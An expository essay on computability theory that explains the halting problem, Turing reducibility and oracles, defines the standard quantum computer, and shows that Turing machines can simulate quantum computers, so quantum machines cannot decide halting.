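# Whether quantum computers can decide more than Turing machines, and what that means for verifying AI behaviour

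## Turing machines, undecidable problems and what "Turing-reducible" means

No ordinary computer can check the behaviour of every program. Even for a simple question, such as whether a program ever stops, no procedure gives the right answer in all cases. A quantum computer works on different physical principles and may be far faster on certain problems. Could it do the checking that an ordinary computer cannot?

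A quantum computer, in the standard model, cannot decide any problem that a Turing machine cannot. One short explanation is that quantum computation is "Turing-reducible", but this misuses the term, because Turing reducibility is a relation between two problems, not a property of a computer. Stating the reason correctly requires a little computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that classifies problems by whether any algorithm can solve them.

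### Turing machines and what they compute

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes an imaginary machine that is simple enough to prove theorems about and, Turing argued, general enough to carry out any calculation a person could do by rule. The details vary between textbooks. In *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025), the machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank; a head that scans one cell at a time; and a control that is always in one of finitely many states. A finite list of rules determines what the machine does. Each rule specifies the current state, the scanned symbol, one action (write a symbol or move one cell left or right) and the next state. The machine halts if no rule fits the current state and symbol.

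Two rules are enough to add one to a number written as a row of 1s:

- in state A, scanning a 1: move right, stay in state A;
- in state A, scanning a blank: write a 1, go to state B.

The head starts on the leftmost 1 of 111, moves right to the first blank and writes a 1 there. The machine then enters state B, which has no rules, so it halts with 1111 on the tape.

A function is Turing-computable if some Turing machine calculates it, halting with the right output wherever the function is defined. Many machines do not halt on every input. For example, a machine might halve a number n by trying m = 0, 1, 2 and so on until 2m equals n. Given 10, it stops at 5, but given 7, it searches forever. The function it computes is partial, meaning that some inputs have no output, whereas a total function has an output for every input.

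A machine is a finite list of rules, so it can be coded as a whole number. Turing did this for his first example, a four-state machine that prints 010101 endlessly, and got a 47-digit number. He then designed a universal machine, which takes the code of any other machine and carries out that machine's steps. Such a code is called a program here. Because programs are numbers, they can all be put in a single numbered list, and one program can take another program, or itself, as its input.

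### Decidable and semi-decidable problems

In computability theory, a yes-or-no problem is a family of questions, one for each input, such as "is n prime?" for every n. The problem is decidable if a single algorithm halts with the right answer on every input. Primality is decidable because an algorithm can divide n by each smaller number greater than 1. Bédard points out that every problem with finitely many inputs is also decidable, since the algorithm can simply contain a list of the answers. Someone would still have to find the right list, but a problem is decidable as long as the algorithm exists. Undecidability is therefore a property of an infinite family of questions, not of any single question in it.

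A problem is semi-decidable when an algorithm halts on every yes-instance but may run forever on a no-instance. For example, an algorithm can look for an integer solution to a polynomial equation with integer coefficients by trying all combinations of integers in order and stopping when one fits. The search finds a solution if there is one. Otherwise it never ends, and the lack of a result so far never proves that there is no solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this problem for every equation.

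A problem is decidable exactly when both it and its complement (the same problem with yes and no swapped) are semi-decidable. The logician Emil Post stated this result in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives the short proof. If one algorithm halts on exactly the yes-instances and another on exactly the no-instances, we can decide the problem by alternating between their steps until one halts. One of them must halt, and which one does gives the answer.

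### Why no program decides halting

The halting problem asks, for a given program and input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose that some program H decides it. Given the numbers i and j, H always halts, with output 1 if program i halts on input j and output 0 if program i runs forever. Now use H as a component of a second program, D, which takes a single number i and does the following:

1. Run H on the pair (i, i), to find out whether program i halts when its input is its own number.
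2. If H outputs 1, enter an endless loop.
3. If H outputs 0, halt.

D is a program, so it has some number d in the list. If D halts on input d, then H must have output 0 on (d, d), which means that program d runs forever on input d. But program d is D, so D does not halt on d. If D runs forever on d, it must be in the loop in step 2, since H always halts. Then H output 1, which means that D halts on d. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

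The name "diagonal argument" comes from picturing a grid with a row for each program and a column for each input. D does the opposite of program 1 in column 1, of program 2 in column 2, and so on down the diagonal. D therefore differs from every row, but as a program it would have to be one of them.

Halting is nonetheless semi-decidable, because the universal machine can run the program and output "yes" if it stops. The opposite problem, whether a program runs forever, is not semi-decidable, because if it were, halting would be decidable by Post's result. Many programs loop in easily recognised ways, and a checker can have a rule for each such pattern, but no single algorithm can detect every program that runs forever without also flagging some that halt.

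Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary machine will go on printing digits forever. The halting problem is a later formulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) traces to Martin Davis in the early 1950s. The argument for both is much the same.

The contradiction arises whatever method H uses, as long as H is always right and D is in the numbered list. D is in the list because H is a Turing machine. A device that was not a Turing machine, and that no Turing machine could imitate, might therefore decide halting for Turing machines without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the theorem limits Turing machines and does not by itself limit machines in general.

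### Oracles, reductions and degrees

Mathematicians compare undecidable problems by supposing one of them solved and working out what else would then be solvable. Consider the question whether a program ever prints the symbol 0. Given a program P and an input x, write a new program that runs P on x, with some other symbol replacing 0 throughout, and prints a 0 only if that run comes to an end. The new program prints a 0 exactly when P halts on x. Anyone who could decide the printing question could therefore decide halting, and so the printing question is undecidable. (Turing proved this in 1936 by a longer route. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial property of the function that a program computes.)

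This is a many-one reduction, which converts each instance of one problem into a single instance of another with the same answer. Turing reduction, which Turing introduced in 1939, is more permissive. It uses an oracle, an imagined device that answers every instance of one fixed problem in a single step. Problem A is Turing-reducible to problem B, written A ≤<sub>T</sub> B, if a Turing machine with an oracle for B can decide A. The machine may query the oracle as many times as it needs, choose later queries based on earlier answers, and process the answers however its program specifies. For example, it can decide whether exactly one of two programs halts by querying a halting oracle about each program and comparing the answers.

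Some problems are Turing-reducible to the halting problem but not many-one reducible to it. One example is deciding whether a program runs forever, which we can do by asking once whether the program halts and reversing the answer. A many-one reduction is impossible here because the halting problem is semi-decidable, so any problem many-one reducible to it must be semi-decidable too, and deciding whether a program runs forever is not.

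Two problems have the same Turing degree if each is Turing-reducible to the other. *Turing reducibility and Turing degrees* (Hodes, 1998) describes these degrees as the units of complexity for this kind of comparison. All decidable problems share the lowest degree. The halting problem has a higher degree, and the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program halts on every input has a higher one still, since even a machine with a halting oracle cannot solve it. There is no highest degree, because the diagonal argument applies to machines with any given oracle and shows that none of them can decide which machines with that oracle halt.

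### What the phrase can mean when said of a computer

"The quantum model is Turing-reducible" is an incomplete statement, because Turing reducibility is a relation between two problems and the statement names neither. A natural and useful reading is that every problem the model can decide is Turing-reducible to the empty set, which stands for the problem whose answer is always "no". An oracle for that problem adds nothing, since a program can output "no" every time without one. Being reducible to the empty set is therefore the same as being decidable by an ordinary Turing machine. On this reading, the statement means that a Turing machine can decide every problem the model decides or, more generally, compute every function the model computes.

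A problem A is Turing-reducible to a problem B if a Turing machine could decide A given an oracle that decides B. So if B is solvable, A is too, and if A is unsolvable, so is B. Every semi-decidable problem is Turing-reducible to the halting problem. The halting problem is also trivially reducible to itself, because the machine can pass the question straight to the oracle, so a problem can be reducible to another and still be unsolvable. No Turing machine can decide the halting problem, so reducing A to it doesn't give an algorithm for A, although A may have one for some other reason.

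A problem is Turing-reducible to the empty set exactly when a Turing machine can decide it. Suppose that every problem a quantum computer can decide is reducible in this way. Then a quantum computer that decided the halting problem would imply a Turing machine that decided it, and no such Turing machine exists. The supposition would therefore extend the diagonal proof, which directly rules out only Turing machines as the halting decider H, to quantum computers. The supposition is a mathematical claim about a particular model of quantum computation, and it needs a proof.

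### The Church-Turing thesis, and speed

The Church-Turing thesis cannot replace that proof, because it is narrower than the claim people often quote it as making, that Turing machines can do whatever any computer can. The thesis, which Turing and Alonzo Church put forward in 1936, is that any function with an effective method is Turing-computable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a method is effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight from the person following it.

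Because "effective method" is an informal idea, the Church–Turing thesis is not a theorem like the undecidability of halting, but the case for it is strong. Church's definition of calculability looked nothing like Turing's but picked out the same functions, as has every serious attempt since. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that such agreement could reflect a shared mistake. Turing's own analysis is stronger evidence. He argued that a person calculating by rule can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and have only finitely many distinguishable states of mind, and that a Turing machine can reproduce any process with those limits. Kurt Gödel, who had found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", accepted the thesis after Turing's formulation appeared.

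If no Turing machine decides halting, the 1936 Church-Turing thesis implies that no algorithm a person could follow decides it either. The thesis does not cover machines that do something other than follow such an algorithm. For example, a machine that performed each step in half the time of the one before would get through infinitely many steps in a finite time. It could settle whether a program halts by running it for that time and checking whether it had halted. The thesis does not rule out such a machine. Only physics could, and the claim that no physically possible device computes more than a Turing machine is a separate one, usually called the physical Church-Turing thesis.

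None of these definitions mentions time. Consider the truth-table test, which establishes whether a formula of propositional logic is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. It is a perfectly good effective method, and with 100 variables it has 2<sup>100</sup> rows to check, about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would need some forty trillion years. The problem is decidable all the same, and a machine with a quicker method might bring it within practical reach. (The extended Church-Turing thesis, that no computer is dramatically more efficient than a Turing machine, is the claim that quantum computers put in doubt.)

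Greater speed does not make the halting problem decidable. If a program never stops, a simulation of it will never reach an end, even if it runs a trillion times faster. Bédard can therefore leave quantum computers out of a course on what is computable. He notes that Turing machines can simulate them, though exponentially more slowly.

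## The standard quantum computing model

A proof that quantum computers can't decide more than Turing machines requires a definition of a quantum computer. The usual definition has two equivalent forms, a family of circuits and a quantum version of the Turing machine. Both use the same few ideas from quantum mechanics.

### Qubits, amplitudes and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. The state of a qubit, its quantum counterpart, is a vector of two numbers called amplitudes, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. Amplitudes may be negative or complex, and the squares of their sizes must add up to 1. (The squared size of a complex number a + bi is a² + b².) A qubit whose amplitudes are both non-zero is in a superposition of 0 and 1.

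Measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. A qubit with amplitude 3/5 on 0 and −4/5 on 1 gives 0 with probability 9/25 and 1 with probability 16/25. The measurement also changes the qubit. If the result is 0, the amplitude on 0 becomes 1 and the amplitude on 1 becomes 0, so a second measurement gives 0 again and the original amplitudes are lost.

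A single vector describes several qubits together, with an amplitude for every string of bits that measuring them could give. Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2<sup>n</sup>. *Quantum Complexity Theory* (Bernstein and Vazirani, 1997) points out that describing 200 two-state particles takes 2<sup>200</sup>, or about 10<sup>60</sup>, complex numbers. But measuring all 200 particles gives only one string of 200 bits.

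One can also measure only some of the qubits. Suppose two qubits have amplitude 1/2 on 00, 1/2 on 01 and 1/√2 on 11. Measuring the left-hand qubit gives 0 with probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If the result is 0, the amplitude on 11 becomes 0, and the amplitudes on 00 and 01 each grow to 1/√2 so that their squares again add up to 1.

### Gates and interference

Between measurements, a quantum computer changes its qubits by multiplying their vector by a matrix. A gate is a matrix of this kind that acts on a few qubits. It has to be unitary, which for a finite matrix means that it preserves the length of every vector, so the squared sizes still add up to 1. Every unitary matrix has an inverse that is also unitary, so another gate can undo any gate's effect. Setting a bit to 0 regardless of its value is not unitary, because the bit's earlier value can't be recovered from the result.

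Charles Bennett showed that requiring a computation to be reversible doesn't limit which functions it can compute, even though ordinary programs overwrite their data all the time. A reversible machine can compute any Turing-computable function f if it keeps a copy of the input, turning x into the pair (x, f(x)). A quantum computer can therefore compute any function a Turing machine can.

Interference distinguishes a quantum computer from a machine that tosses coins. Bernstein and Vazirani illustrate it with a single-qubit gate, usually called the Hadamard gate, whose matrix has 1/√2 and 1/√2 in its top row and 1/√2 and −1/√2 in its bottom row. If the qubit starts at 0, with vector (1, 0), applying the gate once gives (1/√2, 1/√2), and measuring the qubit at this point would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the gate is applied again without a measurement in between, the amplitude on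 0 is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and the amplitude on 1 is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so the qubit is certain to be measured as 0.

The cancellation is easier to see by considering each path separately. The qubit starts at 0 and can reach a final value through an intermediate value of either 0 or 1. Each path has two steps, and its amplitude is the product of the amplitudes of those steps.

| Path | Amplitude | Probability of the path if someone measures halfway |
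|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 → 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 → 1 → 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 → 0 → 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 → 1 → 1 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

If we don't measure the qubit halfway, we add the amplitudes of the paths that end at the same value and then square the sum. The two paths to 1 cancel and the two paths to 0 reinforce each other, so the result is always 0. Measuring halfway forces the qubit onto one path, so we square each path's amplitude before adding, and the result is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each.

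A coin cannot behave like this. Probabilities are never negative, so an extra path to a result can only make that result more likely, and looking at the coin halfway through does not change the final odds. Designers of quantum algorithms try to choose gates that make the paths to wrong answers cancel and the paths to right answers reinforce each other.

### Circuit families

A quantum circuit is a network of gates joined by wires, where each wire carries a qubit. In *Quantum Computational Complexity*, Watrous (2008) builds every circuit from five kinds of gate: the Hadamard gate, two other unitary gates, a gate that supplies a fresh qubit set to 0 and a gate that discards a qubit. Circuits of these gates can approximate any operation that quantum mechanics allows on a fixed number of qubits, as closely as we like. Fixing a finite list of gates also makes the number of steps a meaningful measure,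 because if any matrix could serve as a gate, a designer could call an entire computation one gate and count it as one step.

Each circuit has a fixed number of input qubits, but an algorithm has to handle inputs of every length. A quantum algorithm is therefore an infinite family of circuits, one for each input length. The standard model requires an ordinary Turing machine that takes the length n and writes out a description of the nth circuit. This requirement is called uniformity.

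Without uniformity, a circuit family could trivially solve the halting problem. Let the nth circuit ignore its input and output 1 if program n halts on a blank tape, and 0 if it does not. Each of these circuits exists and has almost no gates. The family decides a problem that no Turing machine can decide, but nobody could ever build it, because no algorithm can work out which circuit comes next. The same construction works with classical circuits, so it does not depend on quantum mechanics.

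Guerrini, Martini and Masini (2018), in *Quantum Turing Machines Computations and Measurements*, object that circuits represent only computations that end, and that using a classical Turing machine to define quantum computation begs the question. The objection is fair if the goal is to build a theory of quantum computability from scratch. But using a Turing machine in the definition does not make the equivalence with Turing machines true by definition, because the machine only writes down the circuit. Whether it could also work out what the circuit does has to be shown separately.

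### Quantum Turing machines

The physicist David Deutsch proposed the quantum Turing machine in 1985, and Bernstein and Vazirani gave the definition most later work uses. Like Turing's machine, it has a tape, a head and a finite set of states. It doesn't need a classical machine to generate its description. A configuration is a complete description of the machine at one moment, consisting of its state, tape contents and head position.

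An ordinary Turing machine has one rule for each combination of state and scanned symbol. A quantum Turing machine has an amplitude for each possible action for each combination. An action consists of a symbol to write, a next state and a move left or right. A machine with three states and two symbols has 6 combinations and 12 possible actions for each, so a table of 72 amplitudes defines it. In one step, every configuration in the superposition spreads into its possible successors according to the table, and amplitudes that arrive at the same configuration add together. An ordinary reversible Turing machine is the special case in which every amplitude is 0 or 1.

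The step as a whole must be unitary. This is a condition on an infinite matrix, because there are infinitely many configurations, but we can check it from the finite table. *On the Halting Problem for Quantum Turing Machines* (Ozawa, 1998) lists equations between the table's entries that hold exactly when the step is unitary. One of them requires the squared sizes of the amplitudes in each situation to add up to 1.

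Andrew Yao proved that quantum Turing machines and uniform circuit families can simulate each other with at most a polynomial increase in the number of steps. Results about one therefore carry over to the other.

### Why amplitudes and measurements need conditions

Two further conditions stop a designer from hiding the answer to a hard problem inside the definition of the machine.

One is that every amplitude must be computable, meaning that an ordinary algorithm can calculate it to any requested precision. Bernstein and Vazirani ask for slightly more, namely that calculating it to within 2<sup>−n</sup> take time polynomial in n. They explain the danger with a coin-tossing machine, in which the ith binary digit of a probability could record whether the ith Turing machine halts. (Uncomputable amplitudes reappear among the schemes for going beyond Turing machines.)

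Requiring computable amplitudes restricts the model very little. Bernstein and Vazirani report that two groups (Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang; Solovay and Yao) showed that the amplitudes 0, ±3/5, ±4/5 and 1 are enough for a universal quantum Turing machine, one that can imitate any other to any desired accuracy. So few numbers might be enough because they can approximate any rotation in the plane. The matrix with rows (3/5, 4/5) and (−4/5, 3/5) rotates a vector by about 53 degrees. This angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so repeating the rotation eventually comes as close as we like to any other angle.

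The model also does not depend on exact amplitudes. Every step of a unitary computation preserves lengths, so an error in one step does not grow in later steps, and the errors of T steps at worst add up. Bernstein and Vazirani deduce that T steps need a number of binary digits proportional only to the logarithm of T, and they conclude that the quantum Turing machine is a digital device and not an analogue one. By their bound, a machine with ten states and three symbols can run for a million steps on amplitudes of about 37 binary digits, and its output probabilities will be off by at most 1 per cent in total. Doubling the running time requires one more digit.

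The other condition is that measurement must be ordinary, meaning that it reads the qubits, or the symbols on the tape, as they stand. Quantum mechanics allows many other measurements, and Ozawa shows that permitting all of them would let a machine obtain the value of any function f, even an uncomputable one, in no steps. The machine would prepare the tape to show the number n, then carry out a measurement defined to report f(n) whenever the tape shows n. The theory allows this measurement, but nobody could build the instrument without already having a way to calculate f. Restricting measurement excludes nothing useful, because a machine can reproduce the effect of any other efficiently computable measurement by applying suitable gates before an ordinary one.

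Ozawa defends both conditions partly because they preserve the Church-Turing thesis, so they are poor evidence for it. A theorem about what the standard model can compute applies only to machines that meet these conditions.

Unitarity, by contrast, comes from physics. Quantum mechanics requires it of any system that nobody is measuring and that does not interact with its surroundings. The gates in Watrous's list that supply and discard qubits are not unitary, but they add no computational power, because we can replace any circuit that contains them with a unitary one that starts with extra qubits set to 0 and ignores some qubits at the end.

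### Computing a function with a random output

A quantum computer may give different outputs when it runs twice on the same input, so the standard definition says that it computes a function if it gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every input. This requirement is called bounded error. A quantum computer decides a yes-or-no problem if it meets this requirement on every instance. If it does so in polynomial time, the problem belongs to the class BQP.

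Any fixed probability above 1/2 would serve as well as 2/3, because repeating the computation and taking a majority vote makes the probability of a wrong answer as small as we like. Starting from 2/3, three runs raise the probability of a right answer to 20/27, or about 74 per cent, and 101 runs reduce the probability of a wrong answer to below one in a thousand.

The probability of the right answer must exceed 1/2 by a fixed margin, so that a fixed number of runs gives the same confidence on every input. If the right answer only had to be more likely than the wrong one, its probability could be 1/2 + 2<sup>−n</sup> on inputs of length n, and the number of runs needed to detect that bias would grow exponentially with n.

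### When has a quantum machine stopped?

An ordinary Turing machine halts when no rule applies, and an observer can see when this happens. On a quantum Turing machine, each configuration in the superposition is a separate branch of the computation, and some branches may have halted while others are still running. Checking whether the machine has halted requires a measurement, which can destroy the interference that the algorithm relies on.

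Some part of a quantum machine must keep changing after the answer is ready, because every step must be reversible. If a finished configuration stayed the same from one step to the next, both it and the configuration just before it would lead to the same configuration, so the step could not be reversed.

Physicists have argued since the 1990s about how to define "stopped" for a quantum machine. This dispute is sometimes called "the halting problem for quantum computers", which is an unfortunate name because none of the proposals gives a way to decide Turing's halting problem.

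The halt qubit in Deutsch's original machine starts at 0, and the program sets it to 1 when it finishes. Deutsch claimed that an observer could check this qubit from time to time without disturbing the computation. In 1997 John Myers objected that this fails if branches finish at different times. The halt qubit is then 1 in some branches and 0 in others, so checking it throws away one group or the other.

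Ozawa replied that checking the halt qubit changes the machine's state but not the probability of any output. His proof assumes that once a branch has finished, its halt signal and output never change. A unitary step keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular, so the part of the vector that finishes at one step is perpendicular to the parts that finished earlier. The squared lengths of perpendicular parts add, so the probability of reading a given output after N steps without checks is the sum of the probabilities that a check first finds that output at each step up to N.

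In *The Halting Problem for Quantum Computers* (June 1998), Linden and Popescu argued that this was the wrong test, because an effectively classical machine would also pass it. They said the test should be whether the branches can still interfere. Some part of the machine must keep changing after a branch finishes, so that part in effect records how long ago the branch finished. Branches that finished at different times have different records, so they never reach the same configuration and cannot cancel. Checking whether the machine has halted is harmless because there is no interference for it to disturb.

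Linden and Popescu also proved that the scheme in an earlier paper by Ozawa, which kept the whole tape fixed after halting, is unitary only for machines that never halt. Ozawa answered that only the part of the tape holding the output needs to stay fixed, and that machines of this kind exist, including a universal one. Their proof does not apply to this version of the scheme, but interference between branches that finish at different times is still lost. That loss may make a machine less useful as a quantum computer, but its output is still well defined because every output has a definite probability.

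Bernstein and Vazirani avoid the difficulty by defining their machine as halting only if, at some step, every branch is in the final state and no branch has been in it before. The programmer has to make the branches finish together, and Bernstein and Vazirani prove a theorem that helps. If an ordinary machine can compute a function in polynomial time, and the length of the output depends only on the length of the input, then a reversible machine can compute that function in a time that also depends only on the length of the input. Branches that run the same subroutine on different inputs of equal length therefore finish it at the same time. Linden and Popescu mention this approach as a possible solution but say they do not know whether it works for every computational problem. The difficulty does not arise in a circuit, because every branch passes through the same gates.

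Guerrini and colleagues point out two problems with Bernstein and Vazirani's convention. No algorithm can tell, for an arbitrary quantum Turing machine, whether all its branches finish together, so there is no way to list exactly the machines that obey the convention. The convention also breaks down if the input is a superposition. One of their examples is a machine that subtracts 1 from a number but runs forever when given 0. If its input is an equal superposition of 0 and 2, half of the computation finishes and half never does, so the machine has no output under the convention.

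Guerrini and colleagues propose adding a counter to the machine. When a branch reaches the final state, its output freezes and its counter goes up by one at every step from then on, so the branch keeps changing, as reversibility requires. The probability of each output can then only rise as more branches finish, and the machine's result is the set of limits of these probabilities. The subtracting machine outputs 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives no output. An observer can check for a result at any time, and any number of times, without changing these probabilities. The counter also records when each branch finished, so here too branches that finish at different times do not interfere.

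Their definition is more general because it covers superposed inputs and computations that never completely end. Decision problems do not require that generality, because each instance is an ordinary string that the machine must answer after finitely many steps. Bernstein and Vazirani's convention is therefore enough to define what it means for a quantum Turing machine to decide a problem.

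## Why a Turing machine can compute everything a quantum computer can

The diagonal argument shows that no Turing machine decides halting. To extend it to quantum computers, we need to show that a Turing machine can work out any answer a quantum computer would give.

We can show that a Turing machine can compute everything a quantum computer can by simulating one on the other, but not by counting the machines. *The quantum measurement problem and physical reality* points out that there are as many quantum Turing machines as yes-or-no functions on the whole numbers, because an amplitude can be any complex number. If we allow only computable amplitudes, the machines fit in a numbered list, and there must be some functions that none of them computes. Counting doesn't show that halting is one of these functions, but the simulation does. The converse, that a quantum computer can run any ordinary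 program, is easier and comes first.

### Running an ordinary program on a quantum computer

Ordinary programs overwrite their data, which a unitary step can't do. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, got round this by turning any Turing machine into a reversible one with three tapes, which works in three stages:

1. **Compute.** The machine runs the original program on the first tape. At each step it writes the number of the rule it has just used on the second tape, so the latest entry always shows how to undo the latest step.
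2. **Copy.** It copies the output onto the third tape, which was blank. This loses nothing, since the original is still there.
3. **Retrace.** It undoes the first stage rule by rule, erasing the record as it goes. At the end the first tape holds the input again, the second is blank and the third holds the output.

Bennett was interested in energy. Rolf Landauer had argued that a computer must give off at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat at room temperature for every bit it erases, and a reversible machine avoids this minimum. Retracing is also useful in a quantum computer, because leftover records of different histories would stop branches from interfering.

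A reversible program takes only a few times as many steps as the original. If the original takes n steps and its output has l symbols, Bennett's machine takes 4n + 4l + 5 steps, so a 1,000-step program with a ten-symbol output takes 4,045. Memory use grows more, because the record needs a square of tape for every step. Bennett reduced it by running a long program in segments and clearing the record after each one. A program that takes a million steps on 100 squares of tape then needs about 20,000 squares of temporary storage instead of a million. If the original program never halts, neither does the reversible one, so the construction also works for partial functions.

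A reversible step is unitary. It sends each configuration to one successor and never sends two configurations to the same one, so its matrix has a single 1 in every row and column and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying by this matrix moves the amplitudes to new configurations without changing their values, so their squared sizes still add up to 1. Bernstein and Vazirani use this argument to prove that every reversible Turing machine is a quantum Turing machine.

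The same is true of circuits. The Toffoli gate, one of the gates on Watrous's list, flips its third bit if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 1, it ends as 0 when the first two are both 1 and as 1 otherwise. This is the NAND operation, and NAND gates and copying are enough to build any ordinary logic circuit. A Hadamard gate followed by a measurement gives a fair coin toss, so a quantum computer can run randomised programs too.

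### Storing every amplitude

To find a quantum circuit's answer, a Turing machine first runs the ordinary algorithm that, in the standard model, writes out the circuit. This gives it a finite list of gates, which it uses with the input to calculate the probability that measuring the answer qubit would give 1 (for "yes"). It answers "yes" if that probability is above 1/2. It doesn't need to toss coins, because it calculates the probability instead of sampling outcomes, which is all the quantum computer can do.

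The direct method is to write down the amplitude of every string of qubit values and update the list gate by gate. Take a single qubit that starts at 0 and goes twice through the rotation gate with rows (3/5, 4/5) and (−4/5, 3/5). The list changes as follows:

- at the start, (1, 0);
- after the first gate, (3/5, −4/5);
- after the second gate, (9/25 − 16/25, −12/25 − 12/25) = (−7/25, −24/25).

The probability of measuring 1 is (24/25)<sup>2</sup> = 576/625, or about 92 per cent, so the Turing machine answers "yes".

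Adding qubits lengthens the list of amplitudes but doesn't change the arithmetic. A gate on one of fifty qubits pairs the amplitudes whose bit strings differ only in that qubit and multiplies each pair by the gate's matrix.

The method also works for quantum Turing machines. Their tape is infinite, but the head can move at most T cells in T steps, so only finitely many configurations can have a non-zero amplitude, and the classical Turing machine can list them all.

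### Adding up the paths

The other method never stores the list. It calculates one final amplitude at a time, by going through every path that leads to it. In the same two-gate circuit, two paths end at 1:

- 0 → 0 → 1, with amplitude 3/5 × −4/5 = −12/25;
- 0 → 1 → 1, with amplitude −4/5 × 3/5 = −12/25.

The amplitudes of the two paths to 1 add up to −24/25, as before. The two paths to 0 have amplitudes 9/25 and −16/25, which add up to −7/25. If the Turing machine squared each path's amplitude before adding, it would wrongly give 1 a probability of 288/625, about 46 per cent, and output "no".

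A Turing machine can go through the paths one at a time. It follows a path to its end, adds that path's amplitude to a running total, then backs up to the last branching point and takes the next branch. It has to store only the current path and the total. This may take an extremely long time, but there are finitely many paths, so the machine finishes.

### How much precision the simulation needs

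The arithmetic above was exact because the rotation gate's entries are rational numbers. The Hadamard gate contains 1/√2, whose digits never end, so a Turing machine has to round it. Because the amplitudes are computable, the machine can calculate them to any number of digits, but the simulation still needs a way to determine how many digits are enough.

If rounding shifts the vector of amplitudes by at most ε at each step, the total error after T steps is at most Tε, because unitary steps don't magnify earlier errors (Bernstein and Vazirani, Theorem 3.7).

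If a computation has 1,000 steps and we accept a total error of 0.01, each step may contribute up to 0.00001. Seventeen binary digits are enough, since 2<sup>−17</sup> is about 0.0000076. Another of their bounds implies that an error of 0.01 in the vector changes the output probabilities by at most 0.04, which is too little to bring a probability of 2/3 down to 1/2.

Those seventeen digits describe the accuracy of a whole step. A step of a quantum Turing machine uses many amplitudes from its table, and their rounding errors can combine, so each amplitude needs somewhat more digits. To keep the output probabilities within ε over T steps, Bernstein and Vazirani require every amplitude to be accurate to within ε/(24sqT), where s is the number of symbols and q the number of states. With three symbols, ten states, 1,000 steps and ε = 0.01, each amplitude needs 27 binary digits. For a given machine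 and ε, the number of digits grows like the logarithm of T, written O(log T).

The machine is called digital because the number of digits grows this slowly. An early version of their paper had a much weaker bound, which let the number of digits grow as fast as a power of T, and Richard Lipton pointed out that this was not good enough. An amplitude corresponds to a physical setting, such as the angle of a polariser, and k binary digits of precision mean setting it to one part in 2<sup>k</sup>. If a machine needed one digit per step, a run of 1,000 steps would require an accuracy of one part in 2<sup>1000</sup>, which no instrument could reach. With O(log T) digits, the required accuracy is only one part in a fixed power of T.

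The precision bound doesn't remove the need for computable amplitudes, however, since a long enough run could still reach any given digit.

### Machines with no time limit

A circuit has a fixed number of gates, so simulating it always finishes. A quantum Turing machine may run for a time that no algorithm can work out in advance, and its branches may finish at different times. *On Halting Process of Quantum Turing Machine* proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a machine's branches finish together. It constructs a machine that runs two ordinary programs, one in each branch. An algorithm that could compare the branches would reveal whether any two programs take equally long, which would contradict the undecidability of halting.

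The simulation doesn't need to know any of this beforehand. It can try longer and longer runs, starting with N = 1:

1. Simulate the first N steps, with enough precision that the calculated probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01.
2. Add up the probability of all branches that have finished with "yes" and subtract 0.01. This gives a lower bound on the probability of "yes". Do the same for "no".
3. If either bound is above 1/2, stop and give that answer. If not, increase N by 1 and start again.

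Suppose a quantum machine works in rounds. In each round, half of the remaining probability finishes, four-fifths of it with "yes" and one-fifth with "no". After one round, "yes" has probability 0.4 and "no" has 0.1. After two rounds, the totals are 0.6 and 0.15, so the Turing machine stops and answers "yes", although branches holding a quarter of the probability are still running.

If the quantum machine decides the problem, the procedure always stops with the right answer. The right answer has a final probability of at least 2/3, so after finitely many steps its probability exceeds 0.6 and its lower bound exceeds 1/2. The lower bound for the wrong answer never exceeds 1/2, because that answer's final probability is at most 1/3.

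The argument requires that the probability of a finished answer never decreases. *Towards A Theory Of Quantum Computability* (2015) proves this for machines whose final states are shielded from interference. Without shielding, a later branch could cancel a "yes" that had already appeared, so a lower bound on its probability after N steps might not hold for the end result. Under Bernstein and Vazirani's convention, every branch finishes at the same step, so the probability of the right answer goes from 0 to at least 2/3 at that step, and the procedure stops there.

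*Using biased coins as oracles* gives a similar argument for coin-tossing machines, in which the Turing machine follows all the branches in parallel. That argument only requires the right answer to have some probability above 1/2. The quantum version also works under this weaker condition, as long as the rounding allowance shrinks towards zero as N increases. Dropping the fixed margin from the definition of bounded error would therefore not let a quantum computer decide anything new.

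So no quantum computer in the standard model can decide the halting problem, because a Turing machine could then decide it too by following this procedure. Quantum computers also don't enlarge the class of semi-decidable problems. If a quantum computer answers "yes" with probability above 1/2 on exactly the yes-instances, a Turing machine that searches for a lower bound above 1/2 on that probability halts on exactly those instances.

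### Quantum machines with an oracle

The same proof works when the quantum machine has an oracle, which is the case where the term "Turing-reducible" properly applies. Watrous describes a quantum query as a gate that takes a string x and one extra bit, leaves x unchanged, and flips the bit if the oracle's answer for x is "yes". Applying the gate again restores the bit, so the query is reversible.

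A quantum machine can apply this gate to a superposition of all strings of length n, so one query involves 2<sup>n</sup> answers. A Turing machine with the same oracle can simulate that query by asking about each string in turn and exchanging the two amplitudes for that string whenever the answer is "yes". This may take 2<sup>n</sup> queries, but that is still a finite number. The rest of the simulation is as before.

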